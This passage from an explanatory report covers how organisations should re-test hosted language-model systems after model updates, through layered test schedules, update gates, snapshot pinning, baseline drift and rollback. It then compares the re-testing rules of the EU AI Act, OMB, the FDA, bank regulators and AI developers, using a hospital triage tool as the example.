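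Small daily runs catch large faults sooner than the weekly run does. If the fault lowered the score four times as much, the daily runs would catch it in about a day and a half, even at the stricter threshold. The weekly run would catch it at the first attempt, but that would take 3.5 days because the run happens only on Mondays.

Splitting a weekly batch of 35 replies into five a day makes little difference to how soon a fault is found when a single reply can prove it, as a Thai word in an English answer does. If 2% of replies are faulty, the weekly batch has about a 50% chance of including one, and each daily batch has about a 10% chance. The expected delay before finding the fault is about ten days either way.

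All these figures assume that another run gives the tester another chance to catch a fault. But if the suite contains no images, it will miss a fault in image recognition however often it runs. More varied test cases would help catch such faults.

### A layered schedule

An organisation can run a cheap, frequent check for any change, and a larger test when the check flags one. The border-input method is cheap enough for the frequent check. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that using it to check an endpoint every hour would cost an average of $0.52 a year, plus less than a cent for setup.

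The check ran once a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 5. The endpoints were also among the cheapest available, so the rate may not apply to the most expensive models. A change counted as lasting if it followed at least four stable days and persisted for at least four more. An organisation that wanted a faster answer could repeat the check immediately after the first alarm.

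The check cannot show whether a change is harmful, so an alarm should trigger the fuller suite. Because alarms are rare, the organisation can make each of these runs large. In the example above, a run seven times the usual size would detect the fault more than 99% of the time. At 2.4 alarms a year, these large runs would add the equivalent of about 17 weekly runs to the 52 scheduled ones, for a total of 69 a year, compared with 364 for a full run every day. If the fault triggers an alarm, the organisation could confirm it within about a day.

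The weekly suite is still necessary because the change check monitors only the model. The check would miss a new filter, a broken search index or an outdated leaflet, and the expected delay for those would still be 10.5 days. The council can schedule tests for predictable changes. For example, it can run one in the first week of April with the new benefit limits as the expected answers.

The third layer is human review, in which advisers read the failed cases and decide whether the new answers would harm a claimant. Badagi and colleagues also recommend that people regularly review a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their automatic scores, to find failures that no test covers yet.

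### Blocking an update until it passes

It is better to catch a regression before adopting an update than afterwards. The proposal that Chishti and Oyinloye published in April 2026 gives that job to the organisation using the model, since a provider cannot know what each customer depends on. It has four steps:

1. Write a production contract that defines unacceptable behaviour for each use of the model.
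2. Group the test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, run each several times, and record the model and prompt versions.
3. Compare each group's results with its own threshold in the contract.
4. If a group falls short, block the update for review, then change the prompt or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and test again.

Their example is an assistant that writes code. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may break the security rules. The council could group its own tests in a similar way, into eligibility advice, answers that fill in its form, and messages from people in danger.

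Chishti and Oyinloye tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable between versions, while tasks with structured output changed more. They set their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to set them well or how many runs are enough. Five runs are too few for a strict rule, because a model that breaks the required format in one reply in ten would pass all five 59% of the time. A rule that allows no failures in 500 runs would have about a 39% chance of blocking a model that fails once in 1,000 replies. That strictness makes sense for advice that could cause someone to lose a benefit, but probably not for a format error that software can catch and retry.

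A gate also works only on updates that the organisation can refuse. If a provider changes a model without notice, the new version is already handling live requests by the time a test fails. The triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose would reveal more of these changes, but until providers disclose them, the organisation needs a fixed snapshot of the model for the gate to work.

### Why fixing a snapshot only postpones the change

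Pinning lets a customer keep the old version while testing the new one, but only until the provider retires the old one. The GPT-5 snapshot that OpenAI is about to retire will have lasted 16 months. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*.

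Even six months' notice can be less useful than it sounds, because the recommended replacement can change. In *Clarification needed*, a customer copied a notice that recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but OpenAI's list now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. A council that began testing GPT-5.5 straight away might have had to start again or adopt a model closer to retirement.

Pinning also means that a customer moving from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Sol gets the effects of several releases at once, which may make it harder to work out why an answer changed. In return, the customer can choose when to switch. For example, OpenAI will retire its GPT-5.1 snapshot on 1 April 2027. A council that used it and waited until the last day would be changing its model just as the new benefit limits arrived. It would be safer to switch in February and update the leaflets separately. Badagi and colleagues likewise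 recommend testing the new model with the existing prompts before improving the prompts.

The tests should not depend on the provider. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools and its feature for storing customers' prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. A customer that kept its test suite and prompts there had to move both by then, less than two weeks before GPT-5 was due to be withdrawn.

### After a failed test

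The council should first confirm the result, unless the possible harm is serious enough to stop the affected replies straight away. Repeating the same run is a poor way to confirm it, because if the run has a 50% chance of catching the fault, the repeat will wrongly clear the system half the time. A run four times as large would catch the fault about 95% of the time. The council should also check that the judge and the expected answers have not changed.

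Next, the council looks for the layer that caused the failure by changing one thing at a time. It can rerun the failed enquiries with the old system prompt, then with the old search index, and then with the old snapshot if that still exists. It should also check which leaflets the assistant retrieved. If the right leaflet was among them, the fault probably lies in the prompt or the model. Badagi and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes fewer tasks after a model update. Tests of its individual steps show that it now passes the wrong dates to a tool, because the new model interprets phrases such as "next Friday" differently. A small change to the prompt fixes the problem.

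Meanwhile, people keep getting faulty replies, about 830 an hour in the example of a million daily requests. To limit the damage without shutting down the whole service, the council can send the affected kind of enquiry to an adviser.

Rolling back is usually the fastest remedy if the council has kept the old prompt, index and settings, but it brings back every fault that the update fixed. In the earlier comparison of two versions on 1,000 cases, the update broke 40 answers and corrected 60, so a full rollback would leave 20 more wrong answers than keeping the update. If most of the 40 concern one benefit, the council could return only enquiries about that benefit to the old version while it prepares a fix. Whichever it chooses, it should run the suite again before restoring normal service.

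The claimants who received wrong advice still need the right answer. To find them, the council needs a record of the model version, prompt version and retrieved documents behind each reply. Badagi and colleagues warn that such records are hard to add later, so the council should keep them from the start.

The council then adds the failed case to its suite, after checking that the faulty version fails it. It should record a new baseline only after that, and it should keep the old one.

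### How resetting the baseline can hide a decline

Suppose the council accepts any update that scores no more than 2 points below the current version, and then makes the new score its baseline. If each update loses 1 point, ten updates will lower accuracy from 90% to 80% and double the error rate, even though every update passed the test.

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed update slightly improved one measure and worsened the other by twice as much, alternating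 which measure improved. In another, the proposed updates got better for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final sensitivity under four approval policies.

| Updates must be acceptable compared with | Steady small declines | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
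| The first approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed the slow decline. Comparing only with the first version prevented it, but in the second simulation that version had become too easy to beat, so updates that undid earlier progress still passed. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations. The council could get much of that benefit by comparing each update with the original version and the best one since.

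These two simulations assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual statistical guarantees fail when the population changes. Feng and colleagues also tried a case in which the better model kept changing as conditions changed. In that case, comparing with every approved version gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, while never updating gave 71.2%.

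Some changes to a baseline are necessary. When the earnings limit rises to £160, the council must update the expected answer, or it will mark correct answers as wrong. But it can make this correction without lowering the share of answers that must be correct.

Feng and colleagues suggest that automatic rules could approve routine updates while experts carry out a full review every couple of years. For the council, that review would compare the current assistant with the one it originally approved. The council should save a large set of the original's answers before the provider shuts that snapshot down.

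## What laws, regulators and developers' policies require

As of December 2026, few official rules set a re-testing interval, and most let the organisation decide which changes are large enough to need a new assessment. An organisation may still not be free to choose its own schedule.

This section compares the rules using the example of a hospital tool that reads emergency patients' notes and ranks the patients by urgency. Its supplier built it on a hosted language model and is about to replace that model with a newer one. The nurses will see the same screen, but the tool may rank some patients differently.

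### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main testing duties to "high-risk" systems, which include emergency triage tools. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The triage tool counts as standalone, though the later date may apply if it is also a medical device. Either way, its supplier does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements yet.

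Once the duties apply, the supplier must assess the tool against the Act's requirements before selling it, then monitor it for as long as it is in use. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires suppliers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", in proportion to the risk. It sets no interval, so a supplier could test daily or yearly, as long as it justifies the choice in its monitoring plan.

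The plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the public does not normally see. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. Under the amended Act, the Commission only has to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves suppliers three months to use the template before the first duties begin.

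Replacing the language model would require a new assessment if it counted as a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The triage tool's purpose would stay the same, so an unplanned replacement would count only if it affected compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate. The supplier would have to test the new version to determine this. If the hospital made a substantial modification itself, it would take over the supplier's legal duties.

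### Pilots under Article 60

The Act exempts most research and testing before a product's launch, but the copy of its text in the archive ETO AGORA makes clear that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A supplier that wants to try an unreleased high-risk system on real patients must therefore follow separate rules, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* gives in their amended form:

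- The supplier writes a testing plan and submits it to the national market surveillance authority.
- The authority has 30 days to answer. Silence counts as approval, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval.
- The supplier registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The supplier can extend it by another six after notifying the authority.

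The authority can suspend or end the test, or require changes to it, under Article 76, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Only authorities and the Commission can see the database entry unless the supplier agrees to make it public.

The Digital Omnibus extended these rules to some AI systems in regulated products. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products.

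Article 60 covers only systems that are not yet on the market. A hospital that buys a finished tool and pilots it in one department is using the product, so it needs no approval under this article. The time limit also restricts what a supplier can learn. Twelve months is long enough to see whether a triage tool sends urgent patients to the wrong queue, but too short to see slow outcomes such as interval cancers.

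### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The developer of the language model inside the triage tool is subject to other rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and does set an interval.

A developer that signs this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, describing its risks and the evaluations used to assess them. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

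The developer must make an earlier update if an event such as further training, new tools or a serious incident materially undermines the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. When the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

This is one of the clearest re-testing duties in these regimes, but it concerns large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. A model could pass every evaluation in the report and still misjudge chest pain. The hospital would not normally see the full report, because the Code only requires developers to publish a summary, and only where necessary.

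### US federal agencies

The US government makes the agency that uses an AI system, not the supplier, responsible for testing it. The Office of Management and Budget set the rules in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the rules.

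The memorandum presumes that AI for assessing patients' risk is high-impact, so it would cover the triage tool in a federal veterans' hospital but not in a private one. The tool would not be exempt merely because a nurse makes the final decision.

Before deployment, the agency must test the tool in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the agency cannot see the model or its data, it must test the tool another way, such as by sending it questions and examining its answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which includes a schedule for reassessments and comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool.

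After deployment, the agency must test the tool and have people review it periodically, "where feasible". This monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the context in which people use it. The memorandum lets the agency choose how often to do this.

Agencies must reassess an AI system after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". Replacing the triage tool's model would meet this definition if the old test results no longer described the tool. The agency may need to rerun the tests to find out whether reassessment is required, as under the EU's rule.

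Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on either scale or duration. An emergency department could therefore pilot the tool with less testing than a full rollout would need, although the tool's mistakes would affect real patients. The EU is stricter about testing on patients before launch, since an authority must approve the plan and the test must end within a year.

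Chief AI officers can also waive individual requirements if compliance would increase risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. They must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their test results.

The duties depend heavily on how agencies interpret them. Uses presumed to be high-impact include screening job applicants. Yet according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, the government's personnel office advised in August that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The two positions can both be correct, because the presumption applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. But this gives an agency that wants to avoid re-testing a reason to describe its tool as only supporting decisions.

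In October, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy that allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even a ban on a particular use, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

If the triage tool counts as a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer must also meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

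Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make to an AI-enabled device, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then release a change that follows the plan without applying again.

Suppose the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the triage tool every year on records from new patients. The manufacturer can release the new version only if it catches at least 95% of the urgent cases in a set of 3,000 cases not used to train it, and raises no more false alarms than the original. Otherwise, the manufacturer must keep the old version. The fixed minimum also prevents the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

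A new language model is harder to approve in advance. In its guidance, the FDA asks for changes specific enough to verify, and a manufacturer cannot describe a model its developer has not yet built. The manufacturer could specify a test that any replacement must pass, but the FDA might consider "any model that passes" too open. The FDA reviews the plan before approving it, but the manufacturer keeps the results for each later update on file, so the hospital may learn only that the software has changed.

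The FDA has no general rule on how often manufacturers should re-test AI devices in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the devices' real-world performance, including which metrics to use, where to get the data and what should trigger a closer look. The request created no new duties, but it suggests that the FDA was still looking for methods it could reasonably require.

### Bank models

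Guidance from 2011 advised American banks to review every model at least once a year. In April 2026 three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which instead bases the timing and frequency of checks on the model, how often it changes and how much the bank relies on it. Under the new guidance, banks should normally validate a model before first use, and should monitor models bought from suppliers as well as their own. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

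It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to work out for themselves how to manage these systems.

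The OCC partly filled this gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. A bank "may" assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The law firm stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards, but a bank that replaced the model behind its loan decisions without new testing should still expect an examiner to ask why.

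### AI Live Testing in Britain

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing. It gives financial firms advice from the regulator and a specialist testing company, Advai, while they try out AI systems in real markets. The first participants, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows.

The regulator sees how firms test their systems, and the firms learn what the regulator expects. But firms that volunteer for the scheme are probably more careful than average, so the regulator may learn little about the rest of the industry from their results. Firms also get no guidance from the scheme on how often to re-test a system after they leave.

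### Developers' own frameworks

The largest AI developers have also promised to re-evaluate their models for dangerous abilities. Their early promises used numbers, often based on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Developer | Early promise to re-evaluate | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements (2024) | Risk reports every three to six months (February 2026) |
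| OpenAI | At every doubling of effective compute (2023) | For new frontier models, and for updates with an unexpectedly large gain in ability (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Aim: after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training (2024) | For later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance (September 2025) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind thus replaced numbers with judgements. A reasonable argument for this is that a model can gain new abilities from better tools or longer reasoning without more training. But outsiders can no longer easily tell when a promised test is overdue. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, so a customer who relies on a promise should check the current version.

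Like the Code of Practice, these promises hardly help the hospital. If the triage tool's new model is slightly worse at reading doctors' abbreviations, none of the three frameworks would require its developer to find out. Even the relevant safety results may not apply to the exact version the tool uses.

### The triage tool under each regime

| Regime | Who must test | When the model is replaced | Fixed interval | Who sees the results |
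|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | The tool's supplier | New assessment if the change is a substantial modification | None | The supplier, and authorities on request |
| OMB memorandum | The federal agency that uses the tool | Reassessment if the change is a significant modification | None; the agency sets a schedule | The agency and its internal reviewer |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer | Tests in the plan, if it covers the change; otherwise perhaps a new application | Only if the plan sets one | The manufacturer, and the FDA on inspection |
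| EU Code of Practice | The developer of the underlying model | New assessment before release, if the change undermines the old one | Six months for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer of the underlying model | Depends on the gain in ability | Three to six months for Anthropic's risk reports | The developer; the public sees part |

Only the first three regimes could reveal a decline in triage. All three rely mainly on someone recognising that an important change has occurred, so a silent update could go undetected.

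### The case for fixed duties

Re-testing at a fixed interval does not depend on anyone noticing a change. It also takes the decision to re-test away from the organisation that pays for the test and may not want to hear the result.

Suppose the hospital sees 100 emergency patients a day, and a silent update raises the share of patients whom the tool wrongly ranks as non-urgent from 3% to 4%, or one more patient a day. If the hospital tests once a year and the test is certain to detect the change, an average of about 180 more patients will wait in the wrong queue before it does. Testing every three months reduces that number to about 45. If the hospital tests only after changes it knows about, the silent update won't trigger a test, so there is no limit to how many patients could be affected.

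Fixed duties would also make results easier to compare. If every hospital with the same tool ran the same test each quarter, a hospital whose results declined could check whether the others' had too, which would help show whether the cause was the tool or something local. Hospitals would have to share their results to do this, and none of the first three regimes requires that.

### The case against them

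One objection is that the duties require more than the available methods can do. The EU accepted a version of this argument when it postponed its high-risk rules, partly, according to Danish Standards, to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines first. NIST does not specify when to re-test systems.

In the triage example, the hospital needs about 5,300 patients from before the change and 5,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting the second group would take 53 days. If an expert needed five minutes to decide how urgent each case really was, reviewing that group alone would take about 440 hours. A hospital that had to test every quarter might use 200 patients instead, which would satisfy a rule about how often to test but give it only about an 8% chance of detecting that rise.

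This argument is strong against a rule that fixes only the interval between tests, but weaker against fixed duties in general. A regulator could also require each organisation to state the smallest decline its test can reliably detect, as Kaplan proposed for studies of language models. The hospital could make testing easier by running both versions on the same stored cases, which also avoids the wait for new patients.

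The other objection is that fixed duties discourage useful updates. If every new model requires a long assessment, a supplier may keep an old one that makes more mistakes. In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, banning updates gave worse results than comparing each update with every approved version. The AI Act may add to the problem because it largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A supplier could therefore avoid the requirements for some time by not improving its product, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply anyway.

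Suppliers that rent their models often cannot keep the old version for long. If a developer gives 60 days' notice, the supplier has to switch within that time, whatever the assessment costs. An application under Article 60 to test the new version on patients could take up 30 of those days before the first patient takes part. Plans like the FDA's are promising because the supplier can agree on the test before it knows which model it will be testing. For hosted models, regulators would also have to make developers give suppliers enough notice to run that test.
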